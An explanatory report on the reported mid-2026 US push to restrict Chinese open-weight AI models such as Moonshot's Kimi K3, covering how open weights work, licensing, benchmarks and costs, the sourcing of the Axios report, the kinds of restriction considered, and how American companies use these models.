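# The Trump administration's reported push to ban Chinese AI models (July 2026)

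## What are open-weight models, and what is Kimi K3?

On 20 July 2026, the news site Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration were reviving efforts to restrict Americans' use of Chinese AI models. Four days earlier, the Beijing company Moonshot AI had launched Kimi K3, which scored close to the best American systems on many tests. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights for anyone to download. In this debate, a Chinese model is one developed by a company based in China, wherever the model runs. Kimi K3 can run on a server in Texas as well as on one in Beijing, which is much of why a ban would be difficult.

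### Weights, hosts and downloads

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model predicts text well. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

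The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI with GPT or Anthropic with Claude, keeps the model's files and sells access through an app or an API, which lets software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. The developer of an open-weight model puts the files online, usually on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The leading Chinese developers usually do this, but Alibaba kept the largest version of its Qwen model closed, according to *The best Chinese open-weight models*, a late-2025 guide from Understanding AI.

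An American can use a Chinese open-weight model in three ways, and they differ in who receives the data.

The simplest way to use Kimi K3 is through the service run by its developer, Moonshot. Every question and attached file that a person enters in the Kimi app, or that software sends through Moonshot's API, goes to Moonshot's servers. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, writes in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) that with a closed model, the data goes to the company that serves it. The same is true of an open-weight model when its developer serves it.

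The user can also go to a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access. If the host is American, the user's questions go to an American company and Moonshot need not receive them. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026), for instance, added Kimi K3 to its trial service on 20 August. But buying access through an American company does not guarantee that the host is American. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to whichever company runs the model they choose. When Kimi K3 launched, the only company running it for OpenRouter was Moonshot, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. On the day the weights came out, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers on OpenRouter.

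Finally, the user can download the weights and run them on their own machines or on rented cloud servers they control, so that no model company receives anything. Kimi K3 is so large that this requires data-centre hardware, but smaller Chinese models run on a single server or even a laptop.

Blocking an app or a Chinese company's API would therefore close only one of these routes. Worries about where data goes mostly concern that route, but all three raise worries about what a developer may have trained into the weights.

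### Fine-tuning, derivatives and "open source"

Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, so that it does better at, say, one company's legal documents or one programming language. The result is a derivative model, with its own name and often a different owner. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reports that Cursor, an American maker of coding software, used an earlier Kimi model to help build its coding agent Composer 2. He also reports that the American startup Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its model Inkling. That use alone would not make Inkling a derivative, because Inkling would have received text from Kimi K2.5, not weights. Anyone writing a rule against Chinese models has to decide whether it covers derivatives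 and models trained on Chinese models' output.

Politicians, journalists and some researchers call all these models "open source", which is not accurate. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) draws the usual distinction between open-weight releases, which supply the trained weights, and open-source releases, which also supply the training data and code so that others can study and repeat the training. He puts Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen in the open-weight group, along with Meta's Llama. Open-source models, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, are rarer and mostly come from research groups. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. NVIDIA's description of Kimi K3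 likewise lists the size, sources and labelling of its training data as undisclosed. Outsiders can run, test and alter K3, but they cannot inspect the data it was trained on.

Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune, redistribute or sell K3 free of charge, with two conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, has revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. A large American host therefore needs a contract with a Beijing company. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use, so a bank can run a downloaded copy for its own staff without dealing with Moonshot.

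### Moonshot AI and the launch of Kimi K3

Moonshot is one of a handful of Chinese startups building large models, along with DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax. Gordon lists Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan among its backers, and reports that it raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation above $20 billion, with annual recurring revenue of more than $200 million. In October, according to The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Bloomberg put the valuation at about $50 billion and reported that Moonshot was aiming for a Hong Kong stock listing in early 2027.

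Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July through its own apps and API, and published the weights on 27 July. For the eleven days in between, only Moonshot could run K3, so it was in practice a closed model. Axios reported on a possible ban in the middle of this period.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model at its release, but it uses only some of them at a time. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a "mixture of experts" design. Much of the network consists of 896 separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects 16 of them to process each token (a word or a piece of one). Including the parts that every token passes through, about 104 billion parameters are active at a time, just under 4% of the total. Each answer therefore takes far less computation than the model's size would suggest, but the files still take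 up 1.56 terabytes.

This kind of efficiency is partly a response to American export controls, which keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese developers. Gordon quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying that the company did not have "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to focus on research and efficiency.

### How good it was, and what it cost

The strongest models on general sale in July were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot itself wrote that K3 trailed both overall. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) agreed, placing K3 third on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of reasoning, coding and office work. The table shows each model's index score, its list prices as collected by The Decoder, and Artificial Analysis's average cost per index task.

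| | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index score | 57 | 60 | 59 |
| Price per million input tokens | $3 | $10 | $5 |
| Price per million output tokens | $15 | $50 | $30 |
| Average cost per index task | $0.94 | $2.75 | $1.04 |

K3 beat both American rivals, Fable 5 and Sol, on some individual tests. Digital Trends' *New open-weight AI from China is toppling the best of OpenAI* gives Moonshot's figures for two programming benchmarks. K3 scored 77.8 on Program Bench, slightly above both rivals, but its 67.5 on DeepSWE was below Fable 5's 70.0 and Sol's 73.0. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that people who compared web pages without knowing which model had built them preferred K3's to those of either American model.

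These results may overstate K3's abilities. Moonshot ran K3 at its maximum effort setting and used different agent software for different models. Fable 5 also passes some requests to another model as a safety measure, which may have lowered its score on one coding benchmark that K3 won. Moonshot says this happened on 35% of that benchmark's tasks. According to The Decoder, K3 answered more questions correctly than its predecessor on one Artificial Analysis test, but its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that K3 probably did better on benchmarks than it would in practice. He put it at least four months behind the best closed models, with six as his median guess. K3's hacking ability lagged further behind in a British test. Mowshowitz and others also suspected that part of K3's strength came from distillation, the training of one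 model on another's outputs.

Chan describes Chinese models as offering something like 90% of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost. Chan's description fits the cheaper Chinese models well, since Artificial Analysis paid 32 cents a task for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 4 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It fits K3 less well. K3's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but its average task cost only about 10% less, which implies that K3 used many more tokens. Compared with Fable 5, K3 cost roughly two thirds less per task.

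### The fall in technology shares

Stock markets fell the day after the launch. *Nasdaq sinks 2%, Asian stocks drop on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (Towfighi and Isidore, CNN, 2026) reported that Taiwan's main index closed down more than 6% and Japanese markets 4%. Investors feared that good models that anyone could download would undercut American AI companies' subscriptions and weaken the case for heavy spending on chips and data centres. The Nasdaq had lost 1.4% and Nvidia more than 2% by the close in New York, according to CNN Newsource's *Stocks Fall as China AI Breakthrough Raises Concerns Over Tech Market* (2026).

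K3 probably worsened an already bad week for stocks, but it is hard to say by how much. Oil prices were rising because of the war in Iran, Alphabet's shares had dropped on reports of a delayed AI model, and chip stocks had been sliding for weeks. The main chip index was 20.2% below its 22 June record, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times as *Wall St ends lower for the day and week*. Most of that fall came before K3 appeared. The report quoted a strategist who blamed "chip fatigue" and did not mention Kimi.

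Investors remembered January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Within days, DeepSeek's app briefly passed ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rankings and Nvidia lost almost 20% of its value. American shares soon recovered, but R1 set off a series of Chinese open-weight releases that includes Kimi K3.

### The gap in December 2026

Moonshot has since replaced K3 as its top model with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it began selling through its API on 23 October. It released the weights on 4 November. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the new model is the same size as K3 but has had further training, and it costs a third less, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Its licence sets the same conditions for large businesses as K3's.

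The most recent estimate of how far K3 trails the American frontier comes from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a long-running index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. By this measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its own release. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first closed model to reach K3.1 Pro's score. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, and on 3 December it stood at 93 days. The best closed model by then was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points to K3.1 Pro's 337.

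Raschka's figure for American open-weight models is more relevant to a ban. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier. For an American company that could not use Chinese models, the strongest model available to download would therefore have been about three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one.

The research group Epoch AI puts the gap a little higher, finding that the best open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. All such figures reduce very uneven abilities to one number. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces Moonshot's own results. In them, K3.1 Pro nearly ties Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of command-line work (65.7 against 66.4) but scores 39.4 on a set of very hard academic questions where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 65.8. In a ranking based on more than 17,500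 real working sessions, K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall.

These comparisons also assume that somebody else runs the model in a data centre. The gap is wider for models that run on a single server. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article on Mozilla's figures from September, puts the best open-weight model that fits on one server 10 points below the top score on the Intelligence Index, and the best one that fits on a single graphics chip 23 points below.

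## What was reported in July 2026?

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* opened by saying that the administration was "showing signs it could ban cutting-edge Chinese AI models". The sources Axios cited described four measures that officials considered and dropped in 2025, and a newer effort to make American companies give up Chinese models without a ban. None of them described a plan to ban the models.

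### What Axios reported, and on whose word

Axios appears to have relied on four unnamed sources. The table lists Axios's main claims and the source it gave for each.

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| The administration "could ban" leading Chinese models | None; Axios' own summary |
| Parts of the administration had tried de facto bans before, and Kimi K3 was reviving the effort | "Knowledgeable sources" |
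| In 2025 officials considered Entity List entries, a security warning and an executive order | One source close to the administration |
| In summer 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft supply-chain rules | A second source close to the administration |
| Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four | None given |
| Departures and louder national-security officials had changed the balance | None given |
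| Procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure were already at work | One source familiar with government discussions |
| Officials wanted to publicise security flaws instead of imposing a ban | A second source familiar with government discussions |

The White House and the Commerce Department did not respond to Axios' requests for comment, and Axios quoted no draft order or memo. The only person it quoted by name was David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House. In a post on X, he accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition, but he said nothing about the government's plans in the lines Axios quoted.

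Three of the four measures therefore rest on one person's account. Apparently the same person told Axios that the approaches under consideration would have a chilling effect on American companies that rely on Chinese models, and that every three to five months leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. This person sounds like an opponent of restrictions, and opponents have a reason to publicise a plan early and make it sound further along than it is. The claim about lobbying is also hard to check. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that week that he had not been part of any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, but he was speaking only for himself.

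### Three kinds of restriction

Much of the confusion about the report comes from the word "ban", which people used for three different things.

An outright ban would make it illegal for Americans to use or supply a Chinese model. A bank running a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 on its own servers would have to stop.

A de facto ban leaves a model legal but makes companies stop using it. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, describing the method: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." A bank, for example, could keep using K3, but its lawyers would probably advise against it.

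A limit on government use applies to federal agencies, their devices and their purchases. Some agencies had already imposed such limits on a small scale. In March 2025, Commerce Department bureaus told staff that they could not use DeepSeek on government devices, according to a Reuters report relayed in Global Times' *US Commerce dept reportedly mulls DeepSeek ban*. A limit of this kind would not affect the bank, but it might affect a company that sells software to the government, which could find it simpler to drop Chinese models altogether than to keep them out of its federal work alone. Procurement rules can therefore contribute to a de facto ban.

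Both people who told Axios about the discussions in 2026 described something closer to a de facto ban. One said the effort was "slower and more durable" than a ban, and pointed to procurement rules, threats of Entity List entries and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. Axios printed no explanation of "durable", but presumably a company that has rebuilt its product around another model has little reason to switch back, and there is no single order for a court to strike down. The other source described a milder plan, in which officials would draw attention to possible backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger) and weak security in Chinese models, while encouraging American developers to release better open ones. Axios did not say which offices were doing this.

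### The four measures of 2025

The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List. Axios wrote that this would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", which seems too strong because the list restricts what Americans send to a foreign company. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, explains that American companies cannot ship goods, software or technology to a listed firm without a licence, which the government would probably refuse. An American chipmaker or software company would lose the lab as a customer, but a company that only downloads the lab's weights sends it nothing. A large host would be in the hardest position, because it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3 and might not want a contract with a blacklisted company, even a lawful one.

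This is the best supported of the four measures. Reuters reported in June 2026, a month before Axios, that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the list in 2025. The plan for DeepSeek had therefore gone well beyond being "considered", the word Axios used. Reuters did not say the committee had approved adding Moonshot or any other developer of open-weight models.

The second measure was a warning about Chinese AI labs from the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and advises on computer security, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. It would have imposed no legal duties. But a company that kept using Qwen or Kimi after the warning and then had a security breach would have had trouble justifying that decision to its customers and insurers. Banks and health care companies would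 also have had to consider how their regulators might respond.

The White House considered an executive order that would have gone further, allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Axios described the order in one sentence. It did not say what a host would have had to prove, whether it would have been liable for every breach or only for those the model caused, or whether a company running a copy for its own staff would have counted as a host. Whatever the details, hosts would have taken on a risk of unknown size to sell a cheap service, and many would probably have stopped. Their customers would have had to move to an American model, run the weights themselves or buy access abroad. Buying access abroad could have sent more American data to Moonshot's own servers. Ball saw a similar problem with his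 own method. He wrote that if the large cloud companies were scared off, startups would turn to "sketchier providers".

The draft Commerce rules could have had the widest effect, but Axios gave the least detail about them. It wrote only that they used the department's powers over domestic supply chains and targeted Chinese open-source models. Commerce exercises those powers through its ICTS rules, which can prohibit dealings in information and communications technology linked to foreign adversaries. According to BIS, the Commerce bureau which runs them, the ICTS rules implement executive orders issued under emergency economic powers. Unlike the Entity List, they can restrict what an American company buys or uses. A new rule might have covered only Moonshot's API, or also American companies hosting its models, or even downloaded copies. Only the broadest version would have been an outright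 ban.

The public record neither confirms nor rules out the drafts. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduces the department's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, which lists supply-chain rules on drones, trucks and buses, cloud computing and networking equipment in data centres. None has AI models in its title. But officials circulate many drafts that never reach a published agenda, and Axios' source dated these drafts to the summer.

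Axios was right that the idea was older than Kimi K3, since news organisations had reported related ones in April 2025. Axios (2025) expected an executive order on DeepSeek, probably limited to government devices, and said this would be easier than making app stores drop the chatbot. The New York Times reported that month that officials were also debating whether to bar Americans from DeepSeek's services, according to a Reuters summary in Dawn.

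### Why the administration dropped them

According to Axios, officials who wanted to protect innovation blocked all four. That fits the policy of the time. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) reported that the administration's July 2025 AI plan encouraged the release of open models, even though some people feared that China would gain from them.

Reuters gave a different reason for the case it had examined, reporting that the administration held back the listings of DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A February 2026 Reuters report shows that the same motive affected the office that handles ICTS rules. *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, as The Standard titled the report, describes how the administration shelved measures against Chinese telecoms companies, data-centre equipment, routers and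 electric trucks after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce in October 2025. Leaders told the office's staff to "focus on Iran and Russia". Reuters did not list a measure against AI models among those shelved, but the same office would have issued one.

The two explanations can both be true. Semafor had already described the administration as easing technology controls to help trade talks while promoting open models. Axios gave no dates for the decisions, so it is unclear which measures were dropped before the truce. If advisers who disliked regulation were the main obstacle, their departure made restrictions more likely, but if the main obstacle was the trade truce, new advisers would still face it. Reuters' evidence for the second explanation is stronger, at least for the Entity List. The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* reported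 in November 2026 that the government had added nobody to the list since October 2025, even though the advisers had changed months earlier.

### What was said to have revived the idea

Sriram Krishnan, whose departure Axios named, was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI and a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He left at the end of June, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. Sacks had also given up his post as AI czar by then, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) noted.

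Sacks might be able to stop a ban, even as an outside adviser. In May, he persuaded Trump to scrap a planned order that would have subjected AI models to a longer government review, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. The decision surprised and annoyed Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary.

Mint's account also partly explains the "fresh cybersecurity fears" that Axios mentioned without elaborating. Bessent worried that AI-enabled attacks could cause havoc in the banking system, and Kimi K3 seemed to make that danger more immediate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out that K3 rivalled the best American models on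 key benchmarks only ten weeks later. Most of those benchmarks did not test hacking. On 23 July, three days after the report of a possible ban, British and American government testers published a joint evaluation that rated K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models.

Before K3 launched, a senior White House official had already signalled that executive action on open-source models remained possible because of concerns about China, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models*.

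### From "could ban" to a push for a ban

Other outlets repeated the Axios report within days, and several stated it more firmly. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* said that the 2025 measures "have been revived". Axios had written more vaguely that K3 was reigniting efforts at de facto bans, and had not said that any of the four measures was back under consideration. Tom's Hardware also wrote that the government cited cybersecurity as a reason for a ban, although no official had commented. It listed Krishnan among the critics of the move, but Axios had reported only that he had left.

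Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* wrongly said that American companies would probably need a licence to use a listed lab's technology. The Entity List instead restricts supplying technology to listed labs. The Decoder's "slow-motion ban" was closer to what Axios' sources had described, but its headline presented the ban as under way, while its first sentence said the administration was considering it. In China, the state-run Global Times wrote of a "reported US push" and quoted experts who saw it as a sign of American anxiety. By 28 July, Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) described a potential ban as the AI industry's main topic of conversation.

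Tom's Hardware, Hindustan Times and Global Times added no reporting of their own on what the government was planning. All three relied on one Axios report, which was based on a handful of anonymous people. Axios bears some of the blame, since the boldest claim in its article was its own opening line.

### What officials said next

Better evidence came from officials speaking on the record. On 21 July, Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones and that the administration would look into them in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Later that week he wrote that sanctions and Entity List entries would be "on the table" for Chinese firms that stole American technology through large-scale covert distillation. This confirmed that at least one of the old measures was under consideration. But Bessent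 cited theft, while Axios had emphasised cybersecurity, and other officials defended open-weight models that same week.

Two weeks after its first report, Axios was still describing the 2025 measures as tools the government could use. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that restrictions on Chinese models were "still being negotiated separately" from the administration's voluntary scheme for testing new models. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, The New York Times then reported that the administration had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on cloud companies' dealings with Chinese developers before backing off. The Times cited more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials, which makes it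 very likely that senior officials seriously debated restrictions in the summer of 2026. The evidence for the security warning, the liability order and the draft supply-chain rules of 2025 is still limited to what two anonymous people told Axios.

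## Who uses Chinese models in the United States, and why?

Any of these restrictions would affect American companies that already use Chinese models. Nobody knows how many there are, because a company does not have to tell anyone when it downloads a model's weights. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China investigated for seven months, and their joint report of 20 November 2026 found that use was already widespread but that much of it was "hard to track". Most of the evidence comes from companies' descriptions of their own use and from traffic on a single marketplace, and a few surveys provide the rest.

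### What companies do with them

Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. The models summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. A cheap model suits this work because the volume is huge and each task is fairly easy. CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* reports that Airbnb's AI support system cut the average time to resolve a customer's problem from nearly three hours to six seconds and reduced the need for human support by 15%. Those figures presumably compare software with human staff, so they don't show that Qwen did better than an American model would have.

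DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models (a family is a set of related models, such as the different sizes of Qwen). That gave its engineers a wide choice, but the count doesn't show how much they used each family. DoorDash has publicly described one use, an internal system that reviews programmers' code. The system sends harder reviews to an American frontier model and simpler ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model*. DoorDash said this arrangement outperformed its previous one and cost less.

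The committees also questioned Anysphere, whose Cursor coding model is derived from Kimi K2.5. The three companies use Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Other executives have advertised their savings, and a CNBC report excerpted on Slashdot named the heads of the crypto company Coinbase and the AI startup Lindy among them.

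These cases show what the models are useful for, but not how common such use is. The committees' letters to Airbnb and DoorDash cited the companies' own public remarks about Chinese models, so the investigation started from known users. Many other companies refuse to use such models. Willison's *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* quotes Nathan Lambert's view in 2025 that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because of the models' origin, even when running them on their own machines. Nobody seems to have counted those companies either.

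### The OpenRouter figures

Most headlines about adoption rely on data from the OpenRouter marketplace. Several give a figure of about 60%, but the figures measure different things.

*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the House report's figure that 60% of token requests from the United States in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The Chinese share was therefore somewhat lower than 60%, unless Chinese closed models made up the difference. *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (eWeek, 2026) cites a Bloomberg figure that Chinese models accounted for about 60% of the tokens used by American companies in July. It also cites another estimate of 63% for the first week of July, up from less than 10% a year earlier. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* (Rogin and Frankel) also gives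 a Chinese share close to 60%, but of all tokens on OpenRouter, including those used by foreign customers.

The growth is real whichever figure one uses, but OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. A company with a large contract with OpenAI or Anthropic has little need for a marketplace, while developers who want to compare cheap models have good reason to use one. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) put OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens at only 1–2% in February. That is a rough estimate from a weak source, but even if it is several times too low, OpenRouter's shares can't be taken as those of the whole market. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) nevertheless cites a study of OpenRouter's traffic as showing that Chinese open models reached 30% of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025.

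Token counts also overstate the commercial importance of cheap models. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) notes that premium companies' tokens cost 10 to 30 times more. If 60 of every 100 tokens went to cheap models and the other 40 cost ten times as much each, the cheap models would receive only 13% of the money.

OpenRouter's records omit models that companies download and run themselves. Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries would not appear in them if Airbnb runs the models itself, and the House report warned that such records could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. OpenRouter probably overstates the Chinese share of the hosted market, but it is hard to say whether that error is larger than the one from omitting self-hosted use.

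Downloads are no better as a measure. Ramaswamy and Perault report that Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face by January 2026, but that is a worldwide total, and it includes files that people downloaded and never used. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives a more useful figure, Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and other adaptations of open models, which rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. People who adapt a model have done at least some work with it, but many of them are hobbyists or live outside the United States.

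### Where the "80%" came from

The widely repeated claim that 80% of American startups use Chinese models began with Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Speaking to The Economist in August 2025 about entrepreneurs who pitch to his firm, he said, "I'd say there's an 80% chance they're using a Chinese open-source model."

Casado later explained that he meant 80% of the startups that used open-source models, and that such startups made up 20–30% of new applicants, according to CIW. That works out to 16–24% of new applicants. The estimate was also one investor's impression of the companies that came to one firm.

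Andreessen Horowitz has since used the figure more carefully. Ramaswamy and Perault, writing for the firm in April 2026, apply the 80% to developers who build with open-source tools. But China Economic Review's *Taking the lead* gives the figure as around 80% of US tech startups, citing Reuters. This error makes Chinese models look three to five times as common among startups as Casado's explanation would suggest.

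### What the surveys add

In a newer survey by the startup accelerator Y Combinator, nearly half of the founders in its network who replied used open-weight models to power their products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that nearly half of the companies ran most of their production work on such models, mostly through American hosts or on their own hardware.

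In either version, the figure covers open-weight models from any country. It comes from a letter opposing a ban, and nobody has independently checked it. Founders of software startups try new models more readily than a bank or a hospital would, so the figure is not good evidence about American business in general.

Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 engineers who build AI products and also found that nearly half used open-weight models. Almost all of them used closed models as well. In Mozilla's worldwide developer survey, 79% used open models and half used both kinds. The surveys' estimates of open-model use differ considerably, probably because they sampled different groups. But both suggest that developers mostly use open models alongside closed ones, as DoorDash does in its code reviews, rather than in place of them.

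### Why companies choose them

Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told the committees that they select models on performance, cost, latency (the delay before an answer arrives) and flexibility, according to Uren. Airbnb had earlier called Qwen "fast and cheap", a phrase the chairmen quoted to the company in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). A smaller model is both faster and less expensive to run because it does fewer calculations for each token. A company that runs its own copy also does not have to share hardware with a host's other customers.

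Flexibility mostly means fine-tuning. Airbnb said closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". Some closed labs also let customers fine-tune a model, but the fine-tuned version stays on the lab's servers. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model keeps the new weights.

A company that keeps a model's weights also controls its own data and its access to the model. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines, and the developer can't withdraw or change a model the hospital has already downloaded. Users did lose access to models in June 2026, when the Commerce Department shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 around the world over cybersecurity concerns, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, and its founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction" of frontier models. In July, according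 to preliminary accounts cited by the Atlantic Council, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems to investigate a security breach after hosted models had blocked the work.

An American open-weight model would offer the same control and flexibility, but companies chose Chinese ones because they were better or cheaper than the American models available to download at the time.

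### How much cheaper are they?

The House report found that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones, though the gap depends on the models compared.

Airbnb handles 250,000 support cases a day. If each case took 3,000 input tokens to read and 300 output tokens to summarize, a company with that volume would use 750 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a day. The table uses the current list price of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the July list prices of the two American models that Kimi K3 competed with at its launch.

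| | Input, per day | Output, per day | Total, per day | Total, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $1,500 | $750 | $2,250 | $0.8 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $3,750 | $2,250 | $6,000 | $2.2 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | $7,500 | $3,750 | $11,250 | $4.1 million |

In this example, Fable 5 costs five times as much as K3.1 Pro, and Sol a little under three times as much. The real difference could be smaller, because Kimi K3 used more tokens than Sol for the same work and K3.1 Pro may too. American labs also sell smaller, cheaper models, which would be a more sensible choice than Fable 5 for summarising support cases.

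The cost gap is larger for the cheaper Chinese models. Artificial Analysis's July figures show that Fable 5 cost about nine times as much per task as GLM-5.2 and nearly 70 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro, though both were weaker than Fable 5. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output prices on 16 August to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level.

The low prices are partly a result of competition. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Hosts have no training costs to recover, although Moonshot's licence lets the company ask large hosts for a share. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee put more weight on Beijing's support, saying that state funds and subsidised computing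 help Chinese developers carry heavy losses. If the models are cheap because of that support, later versions could become much more expensive. But weights that are already public would stay available under their existing licences, and hosts would still compete to run them.

A company that runs a downloaded copy pays no charge per token, but it has to pay for hardware, electricity and engineers. To save money in the example above, it would have to spend less on these than the $0.8 million a year that Moonshot's API costs. That could be difficult for a model as large as K3.1 Pro unless the same machines also did other work. A small Qwen model would be far easier to run. The House report did not estimate these costs, according to Uren. In Mozilla's survey, 27% of developers named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, making it the most common problem. Only 17%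 complained that the models were not good enough.

### American open-weight models

The House report concluded that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance. Uren agreed that open models from Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines were "just not as good as the Chinese ones". The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) had also found in August that open models from Meta, Google and Nvidia lagged on tests of coding, agent work and general ability.

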